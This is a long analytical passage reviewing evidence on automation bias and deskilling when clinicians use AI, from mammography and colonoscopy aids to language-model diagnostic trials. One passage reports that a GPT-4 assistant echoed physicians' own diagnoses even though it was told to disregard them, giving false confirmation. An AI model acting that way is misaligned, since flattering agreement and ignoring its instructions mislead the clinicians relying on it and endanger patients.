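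The fit between the task and a person's daily work probably matters as much as years in the job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed 37 studies of people using AI to interpret data, in medicine and other fields. People who knew the subject relied less on explanations of individual recommendations because they could decide from the raw data. The studies disagreed about whether such experts showed automation bias, which Ziadeh and Knoche attribute to vague task descriptions and too little testing on the systems' intended users. An experiment with an invented disease is an extreme case of poor fit, since no physician has experience with the disease.

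### What happens in real screening

None of these experiments shows whether patients do better or worse when physicians use AI. For breast screening, there is now good evidence that patients do at least as well. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading, in which the software's risk score helped decide whose scans needed a second reader. Sánchez summarises the trial's three sets of results, the last of which covers cancers found between screenings.

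| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%. If standard reading takes two readings per woman, that leaves about 1.1, so only one radiologist read most women's images. The older American software had found more cancers but also raised many false alarms, while this system found more cancers without raising many false alarms.

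The trial's most relevant result for automation bias is the number of cancers that appeared between screenings. If radiologists had routinely passed over visible cancers because the AI gave the films a low score, more women in the AI group should have developed symptoms before their next screening. Slightly fewer did, though the difference could be due to chance. The margin of error runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, which rules out a large increase but not a modest one. The cancers that did appear were less often invasive or large in the AI group, but the trial did not formally test these differences.

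With AI support, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. The rest of the extra cancers would have been found at a later screening or would never have caused symptoms. Finding harmless cancers also raises the share of cancers that screening detects, so the increase from 73.8% to 80.5% doesn't show whether the extra detections benefit women. The trial did not measure unnecessary treatment or deaths from breast cancer.

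Trials of colonoscopy had similar results. In these trials, software highlighted possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in the video. In one trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. In another trial of 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. Most of the extra adenomas in the first trial were small. Neither trial followed patients long enough to see whether they got fewer cancers.

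Sánchez suggests that aids work well in these settings because they point to a particular place, so the doctor can check them easily by looking there. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the earlier point that checking is worthwhile only when the loss it prevents outweighs the effort. It may also explain why a bare BI-RADS category might mislead more than a mark does, because a radiologist has to read the mammogram to check a category.

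Field evidence for aids that work on patient data is more mixed. In a trial at four stroke centres, software that detected blocked arteries on scans and alerted the team brought treatment forward by about 11 minutes. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a sepsis monitoring system in five US emergency departments. After it was introduced, the share of patients who got all the recommended early treatment rose from 68.4% to 78.3%. Dedicated nurses and remote specialists were added at the same time, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the software.

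Another sepsis model ran in hundreds of US hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had not recognised how poor it was, but it's hard to blame them. Someone who sees alerts one patient at a time, much like the doctors faced with the invented disease, has too few cases to judge how good the system is.

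### Misled about some patients, better overall

The British readers found far fewer of the cancers that the AI missed, while readers in the Swedish trial found more cancers in total. The same software can lead to both results. Suppose that 1,000 women in a screening programme have cancer and that the software flags 900 of them. That split is invented, but the example uses the British rates for the 100 unflagged cancers and roughly matches the Swedish totals.

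| Cancers | Number | Found without the software | Found with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 669 | 766 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 71 | 39 |
| All | 1,000 | 740 | 805 |

With the software, readers miss nearly half of the unflagged cancers they would otherwise have found, but the programme still finds 65 more cancers overall. By the same break-even calculation as for the icing aid, the software would have to miss about a quarter of all cancers before it did net harm.

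The 97 women who gain and the 32 who lose are different people. A woman whose cancer the software missed is worse off for having been screened with it, even if the programme is right to use it. A randomised trial would show the net gain of 65 but could not identify the 32, because each woman's care would follow only one reading of her films, made either with or without the software.

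## Physicians and advice from language models, 2023–2026

A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at the spot. A physician who asks a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) what is wrong with a patient gets several paragraphs giving a diagnosis, the supporting findings and the reasons for preferring it to the alternatives. Sánchez points out that checking such an answer can take much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis.

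A language model writes fluently whether its diagnosis is right or wrong. The same program will answer questions about a rash, a drug dose or a rare inherited disease, and it may be far more reliable on one than on another. Mammography software has a single task, so someone can measure its error rate and tell its users, but no single rate describes a language model. Nothing on the screen reliably shows when a question is beyond what the model handles well.

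### What researchers have argued and what they have tested

*Black Box Warning* (2023), an article on infectious diseases, used Skitka's work on cockpit aids to predict that physicians would follow language models' mistaken advice, for instance by starting HIV treatment too early in a patient with a cryptococcal infection. Other authors add that fluent prose makes this more likely. But *Large language models in emergency medicine education* (2026) attributes this warning to viewpoint and survey papers, and Sánchez found no study that tested it directly.

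A direct test would give two groups of physicians the same wrong diagnoses, but give only one group fluent explanations. None of the studies described here did this. The result is hard to predict, because an explanation also gives the physician more chances to notice an error. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) describes a physician who noticed that the AI had called a patient feverish at 99.6 °F, and corrected it.

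*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on whether reasons persuade physicians. In June 2025, the team gave 315 cases, mostly from examinations and textbooks, to two versions of OpenAI's o3 model. One version could search the literature, analyse images and use clinical calculators, and it showed these steps, while the other had no tools. Three physicians reviewed the reasoning without knowing which version had produced it.

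The physicians judged the tool-using version's reasoning more trustworthy in 265 of the 315 cases, most often because it cited literature or a guideline. Its answer was right in only about 110 cases, so in at least 155 they preferred reasoning that had led to a wrong answer. They were comparing it with reasoning that was wrong even more often, which makes this result less damning. But they could also have rejected both, so they seem to have found a good deal of mistaken reasoning convincing.

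They also ranked the final answers from both versions and from the older model GPT-4o by how willing they would be to adopt them. These are the results for o3 with tools.

| | o3's answer was right | o3's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked first of three | 105 | 49 |
| Ranked second or third | 5 | 156 |

Yan and colleagues count the 49 as over-reliance (23.9% of wrong answers) and the 5 as rejection of correct advice (4.6% of right answers). For o3 without tools, the over-reliance rate was 27.4% and the rejection rate was 52.9%.

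These percentages measure preference more than reliance, because the physicians ranked answers and did not have to decide what to do for a patient. They had to rank one answer first even when all three were wrong, so a physician ranking at random would have put any given wrong answer first a third of the time. When two models were right, only one could be ranked first, which may explain much of the 52.9%.

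### Deliberately flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a more conventional planted-error study, run between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

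| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole gap came from the other three cases and was twice as large there. On that assumption, physicians with flawed advice got the leading diagnosis right about 62% of the time, instead of 90%. Consulting the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups chose to do so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

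The trial had no group without AI, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the lost benefit of correct advice. The 20-hour course did not make physicians immune to wrong advice. The trial also had no untrained group, so, as Sánchez notes, it can't show whether the course made them less susceptible.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), used a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in three of six cases. All 72 physicians were AI-trained and saw ChatGPT's recommendations, but some also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, and the second was a traffic light and accuracy rating for each recommendation, based on the judgement of three other language models. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence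 interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is some evidence that the lack of a warning sign does harm, but the trial did not test the two cues separately.

### Good advice that physicians didn't use

When nobody tampers with the advice, the more common problem has been that physicians get too little from it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

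Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians prompted the model badly or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation. Automation bias can't have been the physicians' main problem, because they would have done much better if they had adopted the model's answers.

In a larger study, *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 250 Chinese physicians wrote treatment plans for difficult cases, and researchers scored each plan by how many of an expert panel's requirements it met. The physicians averaged 53 out of 100 unaided, 61 with reference material and 66 with a system built on MedGPT, a Chinese medical model. The system's own plans were shorter and scored 19 points higher than the plans physicians wrote with its help.

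Some of the 19 points may come from considerations that physicians left out because they disagreed with them or thought them too obvious to write down. Plans scored higher when they included what the panel wanted, and nobody used them to treat a patient.

### Does it matter who goes first?

Unlike the radiologists who followed bad advice, the dermatologists who rejected so much good advice had made their own judgments before seeing it. But the two groups also had different tasks, so the order may not explain why they responded differently. In December 2024 and January 2025, Everett and colleagues tested both orders on the same cases, with physicians seeing the advice either before or after making their own judgments.

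Everett and colleagues built a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the physician's, and comment on where the two disagreed. They randomly assigned 70 US physicians, in small groups, to see the AI's opinion either before or after giving their own. The cases and scoring were the same as in Goh's trial. For the unaided baseline, they used the answers that physicians assigned to see the AI's opinion second gave before seeing it.

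| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| AI gave the second opinion | 82% |
| AI gave the first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Seeing the AI's opinion first made no significant difference to physicians' overall scores. Those who saw it first scored 3.0 points higher after adjustment, with a margin of error from −1.7 to 7.6 points, but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, they scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

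This is to be expected if people lean towards whichever opinion they see first, because the AI was usually better than the physicians. It doesn't show that seeing the AI's advice first is safer. Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the advice, and an order that leads physicians to accept more good advice could also lead them to accept more bad advice. A trial comparing the two orders with some flawed advice would settle this, but none of the studies here did that.

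Physicians sometimes did worse after seeing even good advice. In the group that answered before seeing the AI's opinion, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12, nearly always by a single point. As with the online searches of the 2000s, some of those changes might have happened on a second look without any advice.

The second-opinion order had a less familiar problem, which was that the AI leaned towards the physician. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% of the time when it had not. This happened even though its instructions told it to disregard the physician's answers. (The 3% is surprising in itself, since those physicians had the AI's list in front of them when they wrote their own. They evidently didn't just copy it.)

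A physician who gives a language model a wrong diagnosis and gets it back with supporting reasons may take this as independent confirmation, when the model is partly repeating what the physician told it. The cockpit aids didn't have this problem, since an icing detector's reading doesn't depend on what the pilot suspects. To avoid false confirmation, the model could answer before it is given the physician's opinion, and the physician could commit to an answer before reading the model's.

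Physicians gained much more from GPT-4 in this trial than in Goh's, and Everett and colleagues credit the way they designed the collaboration. Their explanation is plausible, because the unaided physicians and the AI alone scored about the same in both trials. But the physicians in this trial had also had another year to get used to AI. In Goh's trial, 32% had never used a generative model, compared with 8% in this one.

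### Warnings in Kenyan clinics

Most randomised trials have used written cases rather than live consultations, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes. The fullest evidence from real patients comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship but are not physicians. Penda's tool, AI Consult, passes the patient's record to a language model for comment.

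The first version gave feedback only when a clinician asked for it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The abstract doesn't name the model. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but the reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters. Clinicians' final notes included 67 of these recommendations. Yet in 62% of all encounters, clinicians didn't change their notes after getting the advice.

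Clinicians left most of their notes unchanged but seem to have adopted more than half of the harmful recommendations. Some of the 67 may already have been in the clinician's own plan, in which case the AI only endorsed a mistake. The standard for harm is also uncertain. When Penda's own staff checked 100 cases from the first months of this version, they found no unsafe advice in the 99 they could rate. If the true rate had been 7.8%, as the physicians found, the chance of finding none in 99 cases would have been about 1 in 3,000, so the two sets of reviewers probably applied different standards.

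In January 2025, Penda introduced a version that runs in the background and shows a traffic light. Green means no concerns, yellow is a note the clinician can open or ignore, and red is a pop-up the clinician must acknowledge but doesn't have to follow. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of nearly 40,000 visits up to April 2025, in which about half of the clinicians had the tool, which ran on GPT-4o.

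For the first month, clinicians with the tool mostly worked as they had before. The model also ran invisibly for clinicians without the tool, so Penda could compare the share of visits in each group that ended with a red warning unresolved. The share was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the warnings, although Penda's reviewers thought the warnings were generally sound. Penda then arranged for respected colleagues to coach the clinicians every week and showed each clinician how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with their peers', after which the rate fell substantially.

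Over the whole study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to physicians who rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. The raters judged the written record, so some of the improvement may reflect better note-taking. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The coaching also risks teaching clinicians to comply even when a warning is wrong. A clinician who rightly rejects a red warning leaves it unresolved, and so looks worse on Penda's measure than one who gives in. If most warnings are sound, pushing clinicians to clear them will still do good on balance.

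Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial of the tool without such incentives, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). Between April and July 2025, 103 clinical officers saw 9,691 patients with or without help from GPT-4o. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients with AI support and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the result favoured AI support, but the difference could have been due to chance. The plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

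The trial therefore rules out a large benefit or much extra short-term treatment failure, but not a small improvement. It could only reliably detect a halving of failures, a large effect to expect when 98% of patients did well anyway. The control group had probably learned something from AI too, because the trial began in the same clinics four days after Korom's study period ended. As in that study, the records improved, with reviewers more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI support.

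An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial, and what clinicians did about them.

| Experts' view of the advice | Number | What the clinician did | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 | Followed it fully | 195 |
| Neutral | 40 | Followed it partly | 573 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | Did not follow it | 232 |

The panel thought the clinician's decision was unjustified in 716 cases. At most 82 of these involved advice that the panel did not consider safe. In the rest, the usual fault was presumably that the clinician hadn't followed good advice, or had followed only part of it.

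The panel looked only at red warnings, so these clinicians may still be prone to automation bias. A clinician who sees a green light beside a wrong diagnosis is in much the same position as a radiologist looking at a cancer that the software left unmarked. Penda added the green light because clinicians kept waiting in case a warning was coming, which suggests that they pay attention to the absence of a warning.

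Another randomised trial in real clinics looked for signs that physicians copy AI. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), some patients used a chatbot called PreA before they saw a specialist. The researchers then tested whether a statistical classifier could tell the notes of specialists who saw these patients from the notes of specialists whose patients had not used PreA. The classifier did little better than chance. The researchers took this as compelling evidence that the specialists did not simply adopt the AI's assessments. But the specialists may have ignored the chatbot, and the comparison doesn't show what they would have done if it had been wrong.

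### As the models improve

Stronger models have replaced all the OpenAI models in these studies, including ChatGPT-5.1. The newer models should make fewer mistakes, but physicians may catch a smaller share of them.

If a model is wrong in a share *e* of cases and physicians miss a share *m* of its errors, uncaught errors affect a share *em* of patients. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Model is wrong in | Physicians fail to catch | Errors caught per 1,000 patients | Errors not caught per 1,000 patients |
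|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of cases | 40% of errors | 60 | 40 |
| 2% of cases | 40% of errors | 12 | 8 |
| 2% of cases | 80% of errors | 4 | 16 |
| 2% of cases | 100% of errors | 0 | 20 |

Even if physicians stopped checking the better model altogether, only half as many errors would get through as before. In general, a better model leads to more uncaught errors only if *m* rises by a larger factor than *e* falls, and *m* can't rise above 100%. But in the third row, physicians catch only 4 errors per 1,000 patients instead of 60, so having a physician review every answer provides much less protection than it did with the worse model.

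Cockpit experiments give some reason to expect *m* to rise, since people generally noticed fewer failures when the automation was more reliable, although in the 1993 experiment the two steady levels of reliability made no difference. The effect might be stronger with language models, because a better model's remaining mistakes will probably be in harder cases and come with better arguments, whereas a failed gauge looked the same however rarely it failed. But better models may also become better at indicating when their answers are uncertain, which would make their mistakes easier to catch.

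None of the clinical studies described here varied a language model's error rate to test how it affects physicians. Both trials that planted errors put them in half the cases. A proper test would show every physician the same flawed answer, some after nine sound answers and others after 99.

That would take a lot of physicians' time. Researchers would need about 95 physicians in each group to detect a fall from 60% to 40% in the share who catch the error. Those who saw 100 cases would each need more than 17 hours, at the ten and a half minutes per case that Everett's faster group took. A clinic chain like Penda could get a rougher answer from its ordinary records. Penda's tool can run on any language model, so when the chain switches to a better one, reviewers could compare how often clinicians follow unsafe advice before and after the change.

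## Clinicians' attention, workload and unaided skill with AI in use, 2014–2026

Counting the wrong answers that clinicians accept doesn't show why they accept them. A radiologist who misses an unmarked cancer may never have looked at it, or may have looked and judged it harmless. Metzger and Parasuraman recorded air traffic controllers' eye movements, so they could link missed conflicts to where the controllers had looked. A few research groups have now done the same with clinicians who use AI.

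### Watching for boxes

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while looking for polyps, which are growths on the bowel's lining. Detection software draws a box on the video around anything that looks like a polyp. In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* (Troya, Fitting and colleagues, 2022), 21 people, about half of them novices, watched 29 short recordings twice, three weeks apart, once with the boxes and once without. The participants pressed a button when they saw a polyp.

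With the software, their eyes travelled about 6% less (a median of 233 cm per video instead of 249 cm). In videos with no polyp, where people had to keep searching, the distance fell by about 11%. Troya and colleagues suspect that participants were waiting for a box to appear, which would closely resemble the complacency in the 1993 flight simulation.

The shorter search did no visible harm, but it had little chance to do any. Participants found a median of 16 of the 17 polyps with or without the software. They also took about 2.9 seconds to respond either way, although the software typically boxed a polyp after 1.2 seconds. They may have used the extra time to check the box. However, they mistook normal tissue for a polyp more often with the software, a median of six times compared with four without it.

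Moving the eyes less does not necessarily make a search worse, since *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* links a slower gaze to finding more adenomas (precancerous polyps). Where endoscopists look also matters. In a randomised trial described in the American Gastroenterological Association's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, endoscopists found adenomas in 53.3% of patients when an eye tracker guided them towards the outer parts of the screen, compared with 39.2% without guidance, and took about the same time. Troya and colleagues mapped the gaze of only one novice and one experienced examiner, so we don't know whether the software drew most examiners' eyes away from the edges.

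Steering the camera also takes attention, and someone watching a recording doesn't have to do it. Endoscopists might therefore rely on the boxes more during a real procedure, as pilots relied on automation more when they had other tasks.

### Marked and unmarked parts of a mammogram

Radiologists using AI also searched less of the image, but their accuracy improved. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 12 radiologists who read 150 sets of mammograms, half from women with cancer. The AI scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

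| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the breast looked at directly | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Cancers identified | 81.7% | 87.2% (within chance) |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 89.0% | 91.1% (within chance) |
| Reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds (within chance) |

Neither detection nor clearance improved significantly alone, but a measure that combines them did. This measure, the chance that a radiologist rates a randomly chosen woman with cancer as more suspicious than one without, rose from 93% to 97%. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which is fair for the test as a whole. But concentrating on suspicious regions can help only if the AI has picked the right ones, and these averages don't show what happened when it hadn't. In an RSNA press release, Gommers said the AI must be highly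 accurate to limit the risk of errors.

The British screening readers had exactly this problem, and found only 39% of the AI's missed cancers with it, instead of 71%. Eye-tracking cameras recorded both sessions. According to Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, readers fixated 0.44 times per second on these cases with the AI and 0.47 times without it. (A fixation is a pause of the eyes on one spot.)

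That difference is small, about one fixation fewer every half minute, yet the share of cancers missed doubled. It seems unlikely that slightly less looking explains all of the extra misses, unless the lost fixations were the ones needed to find the cancers. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it because it wasn't marked, as Alberdi and colleagues had described with older software. The fixation rates are for whole cases, so they can't show how many readers looked directly at a cancer they then missed.

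Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as saying that visual search changed only when the AI was wrong. Readers couldn't know when it was wrong, so they may search less whenever the AI finds nothing. The test had 14 cancers that the AI missed but only six healthy cases in which it correctly found nothing, so the researchers could easily have overlooked a similar change in the healthy cases.

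The loss of 32 percentage points may also overstate the AI's effect. All the readers worked without AI first and with it six weeks later, and they became generally less willing to recall women. Among healthy women with false marks, they correctly cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. If they were more reluctant to recall women in the second session regardless of the marks, some of the missed cancers were due to that reluctance rather than to the missing marks.

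However, the AI could have caused both changes. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's films with three false AI marks, scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without the AI, but only two did with it. The low scores beside the marks may have reassured them, much as unmarked films did.

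### How far this resembles attentional tunnelling

In both settings, people look more at what the computer shows them and less at everything else. But pilots couldn't see the runway while looking at a highway display on the instrument panel, whereas AI marks appear on the image the radiologist is already searching. The pilots also missed trucks and aircraft unrelated to following the path, while the mammogram readers missed cancers, which they were looking for. The readers are therefore more like the controllers who relied on a conflict warning and looked less at the radar.

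A more direct test of tunnelling would include an abnormality that the AI is not designed to find, such as a broken rib on a chest X-ray marked for lung nodules. These eye-tracking studies did not include one. The closest argument is about colonoscopy, where boxes around small, mostly harmless growths might distract endoscopists from more serious ones.

Henry and East make that argument in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about a Japanese study by Taishi Okumura and colleagues. Endoscopists in that study found small adenomas more often with AI but more invasive cancers without it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese group points out that they found only 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. The cancers also averaged about two centimetres across, so they would have been hard to overlook. The group thinks it more likely that the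 patients differed in some way the study didn't measure.

The percentages in the dispute make the gap look larger than it was. High-grade adenomas, the most abnormal kind, were 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it, but the counts were 79 and 72. The researchers had matched the patients, so the two groups should have been about the same size. The percentages are probably shares of all the growths found, and AI adds many small growths to that total. Among the counts, only the difference in invasive cancers, 31 to 16, is notable, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 25. This justifies a larger study, but not the claim in the letter's title that AI "reduces" the detection of cancer.

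### Time saved and work added

Developers often promise that AI will reduce clinicians' workload, but workload can mean the number of tasks, the time each one takes or how demanding it feels. The 44% reduction in the Swedish screening trial was in the number of readings, which doesn't show how long each one took or how tired the radiologists were.

In the experiment by Gommers and colleagues, readings took about 5% longer with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. If each reading in the Swedish trial had also taken 5% longer, total reading time would still have fallen by about 41%.

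Many marks can add work. AuntMinnie reports that the British readers took a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more. They must have spent some of the extra nine seconds checking marks. But films with many marks probably also contain more suspicious-looking tissue, which would slow readers down even without AI.

Colonoscopy software adds a different kind of work. The review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that endoscopists using it take nine seconds longer to withdraw the camera and remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which are mostly harmless. The extra time hardly matters in an inspection of around nine minutes, but the extra removals mean more procedures for patients and more samples for pathologists, whose time isn't included in measurements of the endoscopist's.

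Some evidence suggests that AI protects clinicians' performance under pressure. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, a ten-second time limit increased the average error by 1.7 percentage points when pathologists worked alone but by only 0.5 points when they used AI. However, the AI's mistakes did more damage under the time limit.

Most of this research did not measure how demanding the work felt. Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers had a lower mental workload with a reliable aid, and so did the students who ran the simulated space capsule. The eye-tracking studies of clinicians report no ratings of effort or fatigue. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) mention in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian trial, that some endoscopists found the software's sound signal disturbing and that false marks could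 be exhausting, but they measured neither. The prescribing experiment measured cognitive load, but its participants were medical students using drug alerts. The evidence that AI can reduce the number of readings is stronger than the evidence that it makes a clinician's day less tiring.

### What airline pilots had lost

People who leave part of a task to a machine for years may struggle to do it themselves again. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Use It or Lose It* describes a 2014 study in which Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew routine and unusual scenarios with varying levels of automation, and the researchers graded their performance.

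The pilots, even those who said they rarely practised, still scanned their instruments and handled the controls well. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. This is a little surprising, because people usually worry that automation will make pilots clumsy at the controls.

Casner and colleagues had not tested the same pilots years earlier, so they inferred the loss from how the pilots performed in the study. The pilots would once have had to navigate without a moving map to qualify, so some loss is likely, but its size is unknown. Other researchers have reached a different conclusion about pilots' skill at the controls. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, who led the best-known study of lost skill in medicine, cite a 2016 study as evidence that too much automation has weakened pilots'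 manual skills.

If medicine followed the pattern in Casner's study, clinicians who used AI would still be able to spot a polyp or a tumour but would lose some ability to reason through a difficult case. Clinical research so far has mostly tested how well they spot abnormalities.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced polyp-detection AI at the end of 2021. From then on, according to The Hospitalist, the centres randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without AI. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced AI with those done without AI in the three months afterwards, to see whether endoscopists who now used AI regularly had become worse at working without it.

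Sánchez reports 795 colonoscopies before and 648 after. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points. HMP Global Learning Network reports a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

If AI caused that drop, it is a large one, because an endoscopist who finds fewer adenomas leaves more patients at risk of cancer. But only the choice between AI and no AI was random. Colonoscopies counted as before or after according to their date, so anything else that changed that winter could have affected the result.

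In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced. Busier endoscopists may have been more tired or had less time per patient. Allan Tucker, also a professor of AI, points out that the endoscopy department went through major changes in the middle of the study.

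The researchers had expected skilled endoscopists to be less affected, so they were surprised that detection fell most in centres where it had been highest. Chance alone tends to produce this pattern, because some of the best centres, like some of the best mammogram readers, will have started with a lucky score. Chance can't easily explain the whole fall across four centres, but it weakens the inference that the best endoscopists are the most vulnerable.

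Osmani also doubts that someone with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. A change of habit seems more plausible. An endoscopist used to waiting for the AI's boxes may keep waiting for a while when there are none. The shorter eye movements that Troya and colleagues recorded are consistent with this. A change of habit is no better for the patient, but it should be much quicker to reverse than a lost skill.

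Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the result as "skill reallocation" in their letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. On this view, endoscopists who no longer need to watch every frame for polyps put more effort into other tasks, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel. This could be a good trade while the AI is running, but the Polish study didn't measure whether endoscopists got better at anything else.

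Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that better trials must first establish whether the effect is real. If it is, they added, trials among endoscopists who regularly use AI would overstate its benefit. Suppose endoscopists find adenomas in 28% of patients before they ever use AI, in 30% with it (an invented figure), and in 22% when they later work without it. A trial among these regular users would show a gain of eight percentage points from AI, although the detection rate would be only two points higher than before AI was introduced.

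### Attempts to find the effect again

Pedersen and colleagues, a Norwegian team that included Yuichi Mori from the Polish study, carried out the closest test so far. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
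|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it and made no significant difference to the experienced ones. Neither group performed significantly better or worse after using AI than before. The inexperienced group's apparent gain of about four points almost disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients, who were older in the last phase. Of the six experienced endoscopists, three improved and three got worse, as one would expect if AI had no lasting effect.

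The margin of error for the experienced group allows a fall of about five points, so a lasting loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but the trial can't rule out a smaller one. The trial also counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, while the Polish study counted adenomas of any size. If endoscopists who have used AI overlook mainly smaller growths, the trial would have missed the change. Some of the inexperienced endoscopists were also still learning, and their progress could have hidden a loss.

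Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish endoscopists did some colonoscopies with AI and some without it during the same months, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether by the last phase. Perhaps endoscopists search less carefully while they are in the habit of using AI, and recover once they stop using it.

The Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. Its endoscopists also switched between working with and without AI for three years. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes results from 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies. When they worked without AI, endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients beforehand continued to improve, and those who had found fewer showed no significant change.

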